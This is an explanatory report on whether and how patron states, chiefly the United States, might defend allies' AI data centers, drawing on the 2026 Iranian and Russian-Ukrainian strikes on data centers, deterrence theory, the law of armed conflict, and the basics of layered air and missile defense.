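# Extending air, missile and cyber defense to allies' AI data centers

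## What does it mean to defend an ally's data centers?

Extending air, missile and cyber defense to an ally's AI data centers means that one state lends its weapons, crews, warning networks or security tools to protect computing sites in another. The protecting state, usually the United States, is the patron, and the state where the data centers are located is the host. Armies have defended allies' airfields, ports and oil terminals for decades, and they would defend a data center with much the same equipment. The question became practical in March 2026, when Iranian attacks damaged three Amazon Web Services data centers, two in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and one in Bahrain, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

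### What there is to protect

A compute site is a data center or campus that trains or runs AI models, together with the power, cooling and network links it needs. From outside, it looks like a row of large warehouses surrounded by machinery. The buildings contain data halls, where optical cables link racks of AI chips so that thousands of chips can work on one model. Electricity arrives from the grid at high voltage, and transformers in an outdoor substation, with smaller ones beside each building, lower it to a level the racks can use. If the grid fails, batteries power the site for the few minutes that backup generators need to start. Chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so pumps carry coolant from the racks to chillers (large refrigeration machines), which release the heat outdoors. Fiber-optic lines connect the site to its users.

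A data center's expensive chips are indoors, but its transformers and much of its cooling equipment stand in the open, where an attacker can destroy them and shut down the site. If the main transformers burn, the site can run on generators only until their fuel runs out, and some sites don't have enough generators for the full load. Manufacturers build large transformers to order, and a replacement can take a year or more. Damage to the chillers can stop a site sooner, because a modern AI rack can give off more than 100 kilowatts of heat and has to shut down within minutes without cooling. A drone with a warhead too small to bring down a data hall can still wreck a transformer or a chiller.

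The most prominent site in this debate is the UAE-US AI Campus in Abu Dhabi. The US Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes the original plan for 5 gigawatts of data centers on 10 square miles (26 square kilometers), powered by nuclear, solar and gas. G42, an Emirati AI firm, would build the campus and operate it with American companies. One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. At full capacity, the campus could use the equivalent of a quarter of the UAE's current power demand, according to Zanon's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026).

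The first phase of the UAE-US AI campus is Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster that G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank for about $30 billion. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* said the first 200 megawatts would open in 2026, and Gulf Today's *UAE to build the world's largest set of AI data centres* (2025) said they would likely open with 100,000 chips. That is about 2 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the servers, network and cooling. At the same ratio, the full 5-gigawatt campus would hold about 2.5 million chips. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* gives a higher figure for 2026, 500 megawatts, but construction progress is closer to OpenAI's figure. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reports that a G42 company has finished the two buildings for the first 200 megawatts and is starting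 to commission them.

The Straits Times reported in September 2026 that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts US troops and which Iran has targeted during the war. By then the UAE was revising the plan, and the later phases will probably go to several locations.

In *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans*, Soliman (2026) asks whether states should defend a data center as they would a hospital or as they would a military installation, and ties the answer to what the site does. A 50-megawatt site may serve local businesses, and a 500-megawatt campus could anchor a region's cloud services. A 5-gigawatt cluster can train the most advanced models and run a government's critical services, which makes it strategic infrastructure. Size is a sensible first way to sort sites, but it is an imperfect guide to the harm an attack would cause. The Amazon sites were ordinary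 cloud data centers, and the strikes on them disrupted banking and payments across a region of 50 million people, according to Joseph Farsakh's *What the Iran War Is Costing Joint Gulf-U.S. Ambitions for AI*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

### The threats, and what answers each

Three kinds of weapon can reach a data center through the air, and each requires a different defense. Cyberattacks require a separate set of tools.

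| Threat | How it arrives | What can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| One-way attack drone, such as the Iranian Shahed | Flies low and fairly slowly on a propeller or small jet engine, then explodes on its target; cheap enough to launch in large numbers | Guns, short-range missiles, interceptor drones, jamming, lasers, aircraft |
| Cruise missile | Flies low on a jet engine, usually at about the speed of an airliner, with a heavier warhead | Fighter aircraft, medium-range missiles, Patriot |
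| Ballistic missile | Climbs on a rocket, then falls at several times the speed of sound, leaving minutes of warning | Patriot, THAAD and a few similar systems |
| Cyberattack | Enters through stolen passwords, software flaws, suppliers, or the controls for power and cooling | Monitoring, software fixes, separated networks, backups |

Active defense stops a weapon in flight by shooting it down, burning it or jamming it. Passive defense reduces the damage of a hit through concrete, burial, dispersal or spare parts. A defender of a Gulf site needs to counter more than one of the threats in the table, because by Soliman's figures, Iran had launched 5,208 drones and 2,201 ballistic missiles by May 6, 2026.

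Patriot, an American air and missile defense system, combines a radar, a control station and truck-mounted launchers. It fires missiles called interceptors, which can destroy aircraft, cruise missiles and shorter-range ballistic missiles tens of kilometers away. It first saw combat in the 1991 Gulf War, and by August 2026 the wars in Ukraine and the Middle East had depleted the supply of interceptors, according to Al-Monitor's *What is the Patriot missile system and why are supplies depleted worldwide?* (2026).

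THAAD, short for Terminal High Altitude Area Defense, destroys ballistic missiles by colliding with them near the end of their flight, high in the atmosphere or just above it. It covers a much larger area than Patriot, but it cannot shoot down drones or cruise missiles.

A unit of either system, with its radar, control station, launchers and crew, is a battery.

### Denial, punishment and extended deterrence

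An air defense battery beside a data center can shoot down a weapon, and its presence may also persuade an adversary not to launch one. The American political scientist Glenn Snyder distinguished defense, which reduces what an enemy can do, from deterrence, which influences what the enemy intends to do. His 1959 monograph *Deterrence by Denial and Punishment* divided deterrence into the two types named in its title, and his *Deterrence and Defense* (1961) treated deterrence and defense together.

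Deterrence by denial discourages an attack by making it unlikely to succeed. *Understanding Deterrence* (Mazarr, 2021) gives the example of a local force large enough to defeat an invasion. Deterrence by punishment threatens the attacker with a penalty afterward, such as nuclear escalation or severe economic sanctions. A state practices extended deterrence when it uses either method to protect another state, as the United States did during the Cold War to keep the Soviet Union from attacking NATO members.

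A simple model by the political scientist Alexander George helps to show why the choice matters for data centers. Yamashita, in *Glenn Snyder's Deterrence Theory and NATO's Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War*, gives it as a condition for deterrence to hold:

p(C + R) > (1 − p)B

Here p is the probability that the defender responds, C is the attacker's cost, R is the damage the attacker expects to suffer, and B is what the attacker gains. Drawing on Snyder, Yamashita argues that punishment has a high R but a low p, because a state hesitates to carry out a terrible threat when the enemy can hit back. Denial has a lower R but a high p.

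Suppose that disabling an ally's data center is worth 10 to the attacker and that C and R add up to 15. In George's formula the attacker gains B only if no response comes, so the threat works if the attacker puts the chance of a response above 40 percent. That assumption suits an invasion, since a defender can drive an invader out again, but no response can undo the damage to a burnt transformer. If the attacker keeps the gain in either case, the condition becomes p(C + R) > B, and the chance of a response has to exceed 67 percent. It is hard to believe that an American president would be that likely to go to war over damaged equipment in an ally's data center, particularly if nobody had died, and an attacker has good reason to doubt it too.

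Denial depends less on the patron's resolve. A defense that stops nine weapons in ten cuts the expected gain from each by 90 percent, whether or not anyone retaliates. The attacker can respond by sending more weapons, so cost matters a great deal. *The Case for Deterrence by Denial* (The American Interest, 2015) argues that denial leaves little room for misreading, because the attack itself triggers the response, and that a great power can use it to protect weaker allies. According to Mazarr, most classic studies also rate denial as the more reliable method. During the Cold War, Europeans repeatedly asked whether the United States would really "sacrifice New York for Paris", a question that doesn't arise in those terms for a defensive battery already in place.

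Cyberattacks are a further reason to rely on protection and resilience, which work whether or not the attacker is known. Freedman (2021), in *The Evolution of Deterrence Strategy and Research*, points out that punishment requires a culprit, and it can be hard to identify who carried out a cyber operation.

Denial is still hard to extend, because a patron has to move forces thousands of miles, often to a place much closer to the attacker than to home. Mazarr also warns against treating the local balance of forces as the whole of deterrence, because aggressors act out of desperation as often as out of opportunism. In the Gulf, for example, Iran began firing on its neighbors in retaliation for American and Israeli airstrikes, so the United States was already punishing Iran and had less left to threaten. Egypt Independent's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026) describes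 Iran's strategy as answering military might with economic pain. An air defense battery might not have deterred Iran, but it could still have saved the buildings. Some strategists would prefer data centers to stay vulnerable, so that states can deter each other's bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage.

### Patrons, treaty allies and partners

The Gulf states' plans are the most exposed. Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the UAE together aim for 8 to 10 gigawatts of AI computing, by Soliman's count. Governments in Europe and the Indo-Pacific also want large sites. In 2025 OpenAI set a goal of ten national partnerships for the first phase of its program abroad. The membership of Pax Silica, a US State Department initiative on economic security, is a rough guide to the possible hosts. The UAE Embassy lists Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom, Australia, Singapore, Israel, the Netherlands and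 the UAE as members.

That list includes both treaty allies and partners. Japan, South Korea and Australia have defense treaties with the United States, and Britain and the Netherlands belong to NATO, so the United States has formally committed itself to respond if someone attacks them. Singapore, Israel and the UAE are partners. They may buy American weapons or host American troops, but no mutual defense treaty obliges the United States to fight for them. The UAE is a "Major Defense Partner", a title that carries no promise of defense, though the Commerce Department cited it in July 2026 when it eased the country's access to advanced technology.

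The line is somewhat blurred because treaties leave room for choice. Under Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty, each member takes "such action as it deems necessary, including the use of armed force". Mazarr explains that this wording was a compromise between European governments that wanted a nearly automatic response and a US Congress that wanted to keep its war powers.

Qatar is somewhere between an ally and a partner. In an executive order that became public in October 2025, President Trump pledged to treat any armed attack on its "territory, sovereignty, or critical infrastructure" as a threat to the United States. A large data center could plausibly count as critical infrastructure. CSIS's *Why Trump's Executive Order on Qatar Marks a Historic Shift* calls the guarantee unprecedented for an Arab country but notes that the next president can easily reverse it. PBS's *Trump signs an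 executive order vowing to defend Qatar* reported at the time that it was unclear how much weight the pledge carried.

Farsakh writes that host governments in the Gulf for decades treated alignment with Washington as a condition of protection, and that the war has led them to ask whether this alignment brought on the attacks.

### What a patron can offer

The most direct way for a patron to help is to send its own air and missile defense batteries and crews, as the US Army did when it took THAAD to South Korea in 2017. The patron keeps control of the weapons and can withdraw them, but its crews share the danger, and the batteries can't protect anywhere else in the meantime. The patron can also sell batteries to the host, which then controls them. The UAE has bought both Patriot and THAAD. The think tank Defense Priorities argues that a state's own power is its most reliable guarantor, but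 deliveries take years, and a buyer in 2026 has to compete for scarce interceptors.

Whoever owns the air defense batteries has to decide where to put them. Soliman describes two approaches, which a host can combine. One is to put a dedicated ring of defenses around each data center cluster. The other is to rely on the national system that already covers cities and bases. This could cost more, since a whole country is harder to defend than a few points, and it could fail if the coverage is too thin. The original Abu Dhabi campus would fit in a square about five kilometers on a side, which favors a ring, but power stations and undersea cables would lie outside the ring.

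A patron can also share warning. When its satellites and radars detect a launch, it passes the track to the host, whose crews then have more time to act. The Gulf already has a good deal of this cooperation. In October 2026, after a deadly Houthi attack on a Saudi airport, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, spoke of the "world's largest air-defence umbrella" over the United States and its regional allies (Al Mahmoud and Harisi, 2026, *US and regional allies shielded by 'world's largest air-defence umbrella'*). Warning is of limited use to a crew that lacks authority to fire, and Alotaibi (2026) complains in *The Gulf Arab States Need a Shield Built for Limited Trust* that Gulf defenses still too often wait for national permission.

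Other help involves no weapons. The patron's agencies can share details of software flaws and hostile activity, or lend tools and specialists to monitor the host's networks. The patron's engineers can advise on protective walls, backup cooling and where to place transformers.

The patron can also leave protection to the host and the companies. A company can pay for concrete, generators and guards, but in most countries it cannot run a missile battery, so active defense would fall to the host. A fair argument for this is that Gulf states put up the capital in many of these deals, Soliman reports, and already carry much of the financial risk. The argument against it is that the campus is partly an American asset. The 2025 plan reserves its computing power for large US cloud companies and other approved providers, and Iran has singled out American technology firms as targets.

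## What happened when data centers were attacked in 2026?

Armed forces attacked data centers in two wars in 2026. Iran struck Amazon's sites in the UAE and Bahrain between March and July, and the United States hit at least one data center in Iran. From late September, Russia and Ukraine struck each other's data centers. In both wars, data centers were among many kinds of targets, including refineries, banks and power stations.

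### The Iran conflict from February to December

The United States and Israel began the war on February 28 with strikes that killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and other top officials and commanders. Iran fired back at American forces and its Gulf neighbors. A ceasefire followed in April, and in June the United States and Iran signed a memorandum of understanding aimed at ending the war, according to ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026).

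American forces struck Iranian missile, drone and radar sites on June 26 (Sampson, 2026, *US strikes Iranian missile, drone, radar sites*). In July President Trump declared the ceasefire "over", and the United States bombed Iran every night for nearly two weeks. July 23 was the thirteenth night, according to the US Central Command press release *U.S. Concludes 13th Night of Strikes on Iranian Military Targets* (2026).

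By October the two sides were talking indirectly, and CBS News' *Iran War Updates* reported that the United States was reducing its troops in the region. The talks then stalled. Hilotin, Borbon and colleagues reported in *Middle East conflict* that in late November Iran set seven conditions for any further negotiation. ABC News reported that as of December 7 the two sides were still exchanging strikes, though less intensely than at the start of the war, and that the United States said it was blockading Iran's ports.

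### March 1 in the UAE and Bahrain

Before sunrise on March 1, the day after the war began, Iranian Shahed drones struck two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centers in the UAE, and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. The attacks caused structural damage and disrupted power, and fire-suppression systems caused water damage in some places. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* cites the Uptime Institute, which studies data center reliability, as saying this was the first confirmed military attack on a major cloud provider.

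Careem, a ride-hailing and delivery app, soon reported disruption from the outages, as did two payments firms and three large banks: Emirates NBD, First Abu Dhabi Bank and Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank.

Iran very likely meant to hit the two Emirati sites, according to *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) in London. A data center is a large target, and the drones were accurate enough to hit it. RUSI suggests three motives, which may have worked together. Iran may have wanted to scare investors away from the Gulf and hurt American technology companies, whose shares drive the US stock market; to warn firms that serve the US military; and to make ordinary people feel the war by interrupting their payments.

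The first and third motives matter most for a defender because they give Iran a reason to attack any American data center, even one the military has never used.

### Why the backups failed

AWS designs its services to survive the loss of a data center. It groups its data centers into regions and divides each region into availability zones, which are physically separate, with their own power, cooling and network links. A fire or grid failure in one zone should leave the others running. The March 1 strikes took two of the UAE region's three zones offline. The Bahrain region lost one zone.

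A single surviving zone can't keep a region going, partly because it can't handle the load. Suppose each of the three zones normally runs at two-thirds of its limit. If one fails, the other two can absorb its work by running at full capacity, but if two fail, the last would need to carry twice its limit.

Many databases keep a copy of each record in three zones and accept a change only when it is saved in at least two of them, which keeps the copies consistent. With two zones gone, such a database can't safely record a new payment, even if the remaining copy is intact.

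Redundancy across zones works well against accidents because accidents in separate places are mostly unrelated. If each zone were down for one hour in a thousand, two zones would be down together for about one hour in a million. But an attacker can make both fail at the same time. *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026) also attributes the failure of standard cloud redundancy to the simultaneous damage.

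AWS told customers to activate their recovery plans and move their work out of the Middle East. MSN's *The Gulf’s AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone* (2026) reported that in mid-September, more than six months after the strikes, a damaged site in Abu Dhabi and another in Bahrain were still mostly offline, and AWS had given no date for finishing repairs. The article also reported that OpenAI still hadn't signed a lease at the planned Abu Dhabi campus.

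That month AWS also concluded that it was "unable to restore access to the resources and data" held only at two of the three damaged facilities. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*, which quotes the statement, adds that most customers had resumed operations elsewhere, from backups or from data they could still copy. The permanent losses therefore fell on customers who had no copy elsewhere. Air defense might have prevented those losses, but a backup in another country would have prevented them too, and it costs far less than a missile battery.

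### A bank in Tehran and the target lists

On March 11 a strike hit the data center of Bank Sepah, a state-run bank in Tehran. Geopolitical Monitor attributes the attack to the United States and Israel and reports that it destroyed the bank's data processing facilities. Bank Sepah handles much of the payroll for Iran's military and the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), the force behind many of the attacks in the Gulf. An Iranian opposition outlet cited by The Jerusalem Post reported that the bank was processing military salaries when the strike hit. A cyberattack had apparently disrupted the bank's services the day before.

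In an August article that Egypt Independent republished, CNN wrote that the United States had attacked one of Iran's data centers. CNN didn't name the site, but it was probably this one. CNN counted at least five data centers that the two countries had attacked by then.

Iran's foreign minister promised revenge for the attack on the bank. Oman Observer's *Iran signals it will hit US, Israeli economic and tech targets* reported that on the same day Tasnim, an Iranian news agency close to the IRGC, published a list of possible targets that included the offices of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia in the Gulf and Israel. CNN counted 29 technology sites on the IRGC's list, including some belonging to Palantir, a defense software company. Oracle was also a target, according to RUSI, and an Oracle site in Dubai was later damaged.

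On March 31 the IRGC again threatened major American technology companies in the region, this time including Apple, according to Daily Sabah's *Iran strike hits Amazon cloud facility in Bahrain*. In April Iran released a video about Stargate UAE, which it has explicitly threatened. In mid-October, during a lull in the fighting, Iran's security chief warned that data centers and the undersea cables connected to them would be targets if the war resumed, the Council on Foreign Relations reported.

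Such warnings could help a defender decide where to put scarce Patriot batteries, and the IRGC did strike Amazon in Bahrain a day after its March 31 threat. But 29 sites are far too many to protect this way, and an attacker can easily publish a long list and then choose which sites on it to strike.

### The later attacks on Bahrain

News reports give different dates for Iran's attacks on Amazon in Bahrain. The CNN article dates the first attack to April 30, which can't be right, because AWS had acknowledged damage there at the beginning of March. Reports from the time give a clearer sequence.

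The next sign of trouble after the March 1 near miss came on March 24, when Amazon confirmed that the conflict had disrupted its Bahrain region. Drones had just attacked the area, but Amazon didn't say which site was affected or whether anything had hit it, according to AFP's *Amazon's cloud arm says Bahrain service disrupted after drone attacks* (2026).

On April 1 an Iranian strike caused a fire at an Amazon facility in Bahrain. News On AIR's *Iran strikes Amazon Web Services facility in Bahrain* (2026) reported that the country's interior ministry had confirmed that emergency crews responded. The IRGC claimed the attack a day later and said it had destroyed the site. It described the strike as retaliation for assassinations of Iranians and as its first action against "espionage" firms, according to Xinhua's *Iran says it hit Amazon's cloud computing center in Bahrain* (2026). That description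 is hard to reconcile with the March 1 attacks, which the IRGC had already justified on military grounds.

The July attack used heavier weapons. On July 21 the IRGC said it had fired cruise missiles at Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain and destroyed it. W.Media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain* (2026) reports that the IRGC called this retaliation for an American strike on a nuclear power plant under construction at Darkhovin, in southwestern Iran. Utusan Malaysia's *Iran serang pusat data di Bahrain milik Amazon* (2026) reports that on July 24 the IRGC again said it had targeted an Amazon data center in Bahrain. This may have been a second strike or a second announcement of the first.

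Satellite images confirm that Iran hit the data centers it claimed to have hit in July, though they can't show whether it did so in one attack or two. Tasnim released detailed pictures of damage to two data centers, in the towns of Zallaq and Askar. Bloomberg News then checked them against independent, lower-resolution images from the European Space Agency, which also showed damage at both sites, according to OODA Loop's *Amazon Data Centers Hit in Iran Strikes, Satellite Images Show*. The Askar site houses AWS equipment and is run by Batelco, Bahrain's main telecoms operator.

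The July strike apparently did not affect Amazon's services, because the company had long since moved its customers elsewhere, as Tom's Hardware noted. Iran fired several cruise missiles at little-used buildings. The buildings still had value as property and as a symbol, and the damage will make it harder for Amazon to return.

The change of weapon matters as much to defense planners as the damage, because guns and interceptor drones bought after March to stop slow Shahed drones would have been less effective against the cruise missiles used in July.

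### Russia and Ukraine

Russia began striking Ukrainian data centers in late September. By October 8 it had damaged or destroyed sites belonging to at least eight companies, according to Meduza's *Russia called its strikes on Ukrainian data centers a ‘forced digital detox’* (2026). The attacks disrupted internet service and television broadcasts. Ukraine had stored critical data on servers in allied European countries, which limited the harm, according to the Associated Press' *This effectively sets Russia far behind in the AI race* (2026).

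The war in the Gulf also weakened Ukraine's defenses. The Associated Press reported that Russia stepped up its attacks on Ukraine's power grid and other key sites to exploit the shortage of Patriot interceptors. A country that promises to defend data centers in the Gulf draws on the same supply.

Ukraine responded by hitting five major data centers with drones in 11 days. Three belonged to Yandex, which runs Russia's leading search engine and much of the country's cloud computing.

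| Date | Place | Owner | What is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 8 | Sasovo, Ryazan region | Yandex | Fire and complete shutdown; the site housed two of Yandex's three supercomputers |
| October 9 | Kaluga | Yandex | Several parts of a 63-megawatt campus went offline |
| October 11 | Vladimir | Yandex | Third Yandex site hit in four days |
| October 14 | Balakovo, Saratov region | Sberbank, Russia's largest bank | Data center and AI hub, still under construction |
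| October 18 | St. Petersburg | VKontakte, a social network | Extent of damage undisclosed |

Later in October, Ukrainian drones also hit a finance ministry data center that reportedly holds tax databases, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drone attacks hammer Russia's finance ministry data center*.

Yandex had much the same problem as Amazon, on a national scale. After the Sasovo strike, it moved work to its other data centers, which were operating normally, though it warned that customers might not be able to create new resources. Antoniuk (2026) reported in *Major Yandex data center in Russia hit by Ukrainian drone strike* that Yandex's network connectivity had fallen to about 70 percent of normal. Ukraine then hit two of the remaining sites. Yandex had five or six data centers in all, depending on the source, and had run drills for losing one. Banking, ride-hailing, navigation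 and AI chatbots all suffered lasting disruption, and arbitration courts reportedly postponed hearings. Russian law also required companies to keep their data inside the country, so they couldn't move it out of range as Ukraine had done.

Of the targets in either war, the supercomputers are the most similar to the AI clusters that a patron might defend. Yandex's third supercomputer was also at one of the sites Ukraine struck, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. All three run on Nvidia A100 chips, an American design that Russia can't easily replace. Nobody outside the company seems to know how many of the chips survived. On the evening of October 8, Yandex said it didn't yet know whether it could restore the equipment at Sasovo.

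Observers differ on how much the strikes hurt Russian AI. Mikhail Klimarev, who heads an internet freedom group, told the Associated Press that they set Russia far behind in the AI race. The Council on Foreign Relations expects a setback for Russia but almost no effect on the global race, since Russia already trailed the United States and China by as much as three to five years. Both are probably right. Most experts expected repairs to take months, if not years, and losing chips does more harm to a country that can't buy replacements.

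As of October 22, the Associated Press had found no explanation for why the air defenses near the Yandex sites failed. Nick Reiners of Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, said Russia doesn't have enough air defense to cover such a big country. The spread of the targets, from St. Petersburg to the lower Volga, fits that explanation. Russia also had only one day after the Sasovo attack to protect Kaluga and three to protect Vladimir, which is very little time to move a battery, site its radar and connect it to a warning network. A defender that waits until the first strike to decide which data centers to protect may lose several of them.

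### When is a data center a lawful target?

Iran justified the attacks mainly by saying that Amazon works for the American military. The IRGC said it targeted the Bahrain facility in March because AWS hosts US military workloads there, and it gave a similar reason in July. AWS declined to comment on the March claim.

Amazon does work for the US military. It shares a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract with Google, Microsoft and Oracle, and it hosts the Maven Smart System, a US military system built by Palantir. But Just Security, which analyzed the legality of the March strikes, found no public information that any military had used the damaged data centers. Sean Gorman, an Air Force contractor, said the Pentagon's more sensitive workloads stay in US-only facilities, though he acknowledged that some contractor data might have been affected.

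The law of war forbids attacks on civilian objects, but an object can lose that protection because of how an army uses it. Under Article 52 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, an object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying, capturing or neutralizing it would offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Neither the United States nor Iran has ratified the protocol, but lawyers widely treat this definition as binding on every state.

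An attack that passes this test can still be illegal. The attacker must do everything feasible to verify the target beforehand and must not attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Lawyers disagree about how much of a cloud outage counts as civilian harm. RUSI would include outages, lost data and damage to other critical infrastructure.

Cloud computing makes each step difficult. Suppose an army runs targeting software on 5 percent of a data center's servers. That use probably satisfies the first part of the test. The second part is harder to satisfy because the army may be able to move its software to another region within minutes, in which case destroying the building gains the attacker very little. The banks and hospitals on the other servers may have no such backup. An attacker also can't easily find out who uses a data center, since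 cloud companies don't publish lists of their clients or say where they keep each client's data. Andrew Reddie, a public policy professor at Berkeley, told CNN that data centers aren't marked as holding military data.

On the available evidence, Iran's case for the March strikes is weak. RUSI considers it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether American or Israeli forces used the sites. The IRGC told state media that it attacked the facilities to identify their role in supporting enemy forces, which means it attacked before verifying that role. RUSI also argues that even if the sites did host military work, the gain would not necessarily have justified the harm to civilians.

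The strike on Bank Sepah raises a different legal problem, because the bank paid soldiers but didn't help them fight. The United States holds that an attacker may target economic objects that sustain a war effort. Many other governments and legal scholars reject that view as too broad, since almost any large company helps sustain a war through its taxes.

Russia and Ukraine said little about whether the data centers they struck had military uses. Zelensky described Ukraine's strikes as retaliation for Russian attacks on Ukrainian data centers, saying "We hit back." Both countries are parties to Additional Protocol I, which bans reprisals against civilian objects, so retaliation alone can't make a data center a lawful target. To justify the strikes on Yandex, Ukraine would have to show what the Russian armed forces did with its computers, and Russia would need the same kind of evidence for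 its strikes on Ukraine. Ukraine does run Delta, its battlefield management system, on a public cloud.

A host can strengthen a data center's legal protection by keeping military work in separate buildings, although Iran's conduct suggests that an attacker may not check where that work is done. Air defense complicates this separation because a Patriot battery is a lawful target wherever it stands. If a patron places one beside a civilian data center, an enemy gains a legal reason to fire toward the site.

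## How does air defense protect a fixed site, and what does AI add?

An air defense crew has to find an incoming weapon, work out what it is and destroy it before it gets close enough to do damage. In the Gulf the crew has very little time. *The Eroding Shield* (Cicurel, 2026), a report for the Jewish Institute for National Security of America (JINSA), estimates that an Iranian ballistic missile can reach Kuwait, Bahrain, Qatar or the UAE three to ten minutes after launch. A Shahed drone is far slower, but it flies low, so radars often pick it up late.

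### One engagement, step by step

The U.S. Army's field manual on air and missile defense (2020) divides an engagement into six steps: surveil, detect, track and identify, evaluate the threat and assign a weapon, engage, and assess.

Suppose Iran fires a ballistic missile at a data center near Abu Dhabi. Satellites detect the heat of the launch, and ground radars search the part of the sky where the missile should appear. The first echo gives the missile's position, and repeated echoes give a track, which includes its speed and direction. The crew and its computers then classify the object by type and separate real weapons from decoys and debris.

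Next, a computer predicts where the missile will land and when. If the missile is heading for the sea, the crew can save its interceptors. If it is heading for the data center, the computer pairs it with a launcher that can reach it in time, and someone with the authority to fire approves the shot. After the interceptor arrives, the radar shows whether the missile has broken up. If it hasn't and there is still time, the crew fires again.

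The interception also has to happen far enough from the site. The Army's manual defines a keep-out altitude, the lowest height above a site at which an interception still prevents the weapon from having its intended effect, and a keep-out range, the equivalent distance along the ground. Planners use the altitude mainly for ballistic missiles and the range for cruise missiles. A data center probably needs a greater keep-out altitude and range than a concrete bunker does, because falling debris can wreck a transformer.

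A crew can fire at one target in several ways. In a salvo, it launches two interceptors almost together. In shoot-look-shoot, it fires one, checks the result and fires a second only if the first missed. If each interceptor has a 70 percent chance of success, either method stops 91 percent of targets, since both shots miss only 9 percent of the time (0.3 × 0.3). That would meet the manual's example design goal of less than 10 percent leakage. But shoot-look-shoot uses only 1.3 interceptors per target on average, compared with two for a salvo.

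Shoot-look-shoot is the obvious choice when there is time for it, but often there isn't. A warhead falling at 2 kilometers per second covers its last 20 kilometers in ten seconds, so a crew that waits to see whether its first shot worked may not have time to fire again.

### Why a battery covers a limited area

An interceptor can only protect places it can reach before the attacking missile does. Suppose a radar gets a reliable track when a warhead is 100 kilometers away, and the battery needs 15 seconds to respond. A warhead traveling at 1.5 kilometers per second arrives in 67 seconds, which leaves 52 seconds for the interceptor to fly. At an average of 1 kilometer per second, it can travel 52 kilometers. If the warhead is twice as fast, the interceptor has only 18 seconds and can travel 18 kilometers. Doubling the warhead's speed therefore cuts the area the interceptor can reach by almost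 90 percent.

The area a battery can defend is even smaller, because the interceptor has to climb and meet the warhead above the keep-out altitude. In 1993 the US Army upgraded Patriot so that launchers could stand up to 10 kilometers from the radar. According to CSIS, this reportedly increased the defended area from 10–20 square kilometers to roughly 50–100. The original plan for the Abu Dhabi campus covered 26 square kilometers, so one well-placed battery of that generation might have covered the campus but not the city. Both Patriot's missiles and the missiles it faces have improved since then.

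The curve of the Earth is the main limit on how early a ground radar can detect low-flying drones and cruise missiles. A radar on a 10-meter mast can detect a drone flying at 50 meters from about 42 kilometers away over flat ground, and from less if buildings or hills are in the way. A propeller-driven Shahed takes about 14 minutes to cover that distance. A cruise missile flying at 30 meters can be detected from about 36 kilometers away and arrives two and a half minutes later.

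Faster drones take away some of this extra time. Admiral Cooper of Central Command told the US Senate in May that American forces now faced jet-powered Iranian drones with high-end sensors, according to the Washington Examiner's *US has ‘flipped the cost curve’ in countering Iranian drones*. Radar aircraft help because they look down and can detect low-flying targets from much farther away. Australia sent one to the UAE in March.

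### How the layers fit together

No single weapon works well against every threat, so defenders combine several. The UAE bought its systems from at least four countries. *The UAE's First Sustained Air Defense Stress Test*, a Tel Aviv University study by Fainberg and Fadlon, lists these systems by approximate altitude.

| Systems in the UAE | Altitude | Main threats |
|---|---|---|
| THAAD (United States) | 40–150 km | Medium-range ballistic missiles |
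| Patriot PAC-3 (United States) | 20–40 km | Shorter-range ballistic missiles, cruise missiles, aircraft |
| Cheongung (South Korea), Barak-8 and Spyder (Israel) | 10–25 km | Aircraft, cruise missiles, drones |
| Pantsir-S1 (Russia) | Below 10–15 km | Drones, rockets |
| SkyKnight (UAE) | Below 10 km | Small drones |

THAAD fires first at an incoming ballistic missile. It can reach targets 150 to 200 kilometers away, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Terminal High Altitude Area Defense (THAAD) System* (2026), and a battery has about 90 soldiers, six launchers and 48 interceptors. If THAAD misses, Patriot can fire at the missile at a lower altitude. Because THAAD engages so early, the two together allow something like shoot-look-shoot (firing, checking for a hit, and firing again if needed) even when neither battery has time for it alone.

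No weapon has to get past all five defenses in the table. A ballistic missile mostly faces THAAD and Patriot. Drones fly far too low for THAAD to intercept, and crews generally don't fire Patriot at them, according to CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks*. The Gulf states instead rely on helicopters, fighters and short-range ground-based weapons to stop drones. A data center with a Patriot battery nearby could therefore be very well protected against missiles but have almost no defense against Shahed drones.

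### Leakage and saturation

Leakage is the share of attacking weapons that get through. If 100 drones meet one layer that stops 90 percent of them, 10 get through. A second layer that also stops 90 percent reduces the number to one on average. With both layers, each drone has a 99 percent chance of being stopped, so the chance that none gets through is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent. A third such layer would raise that chance to about 90 percent.

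These figures assume that the layers fail independently, but real layers often share a radar, a data link or a warning center. Suppose the attacker has a 5 percent chance of knocking out a radar that both layers need, and all 100 drones get through if that happens. The average number that get through rises from one to about six (0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 100), although neither layer's weapons are any worse. A THAAD battery has one radar. Patriot also depends on a single multifunction radar, which the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Army's Patriot Air and Missile Defense System* lists among its main components.

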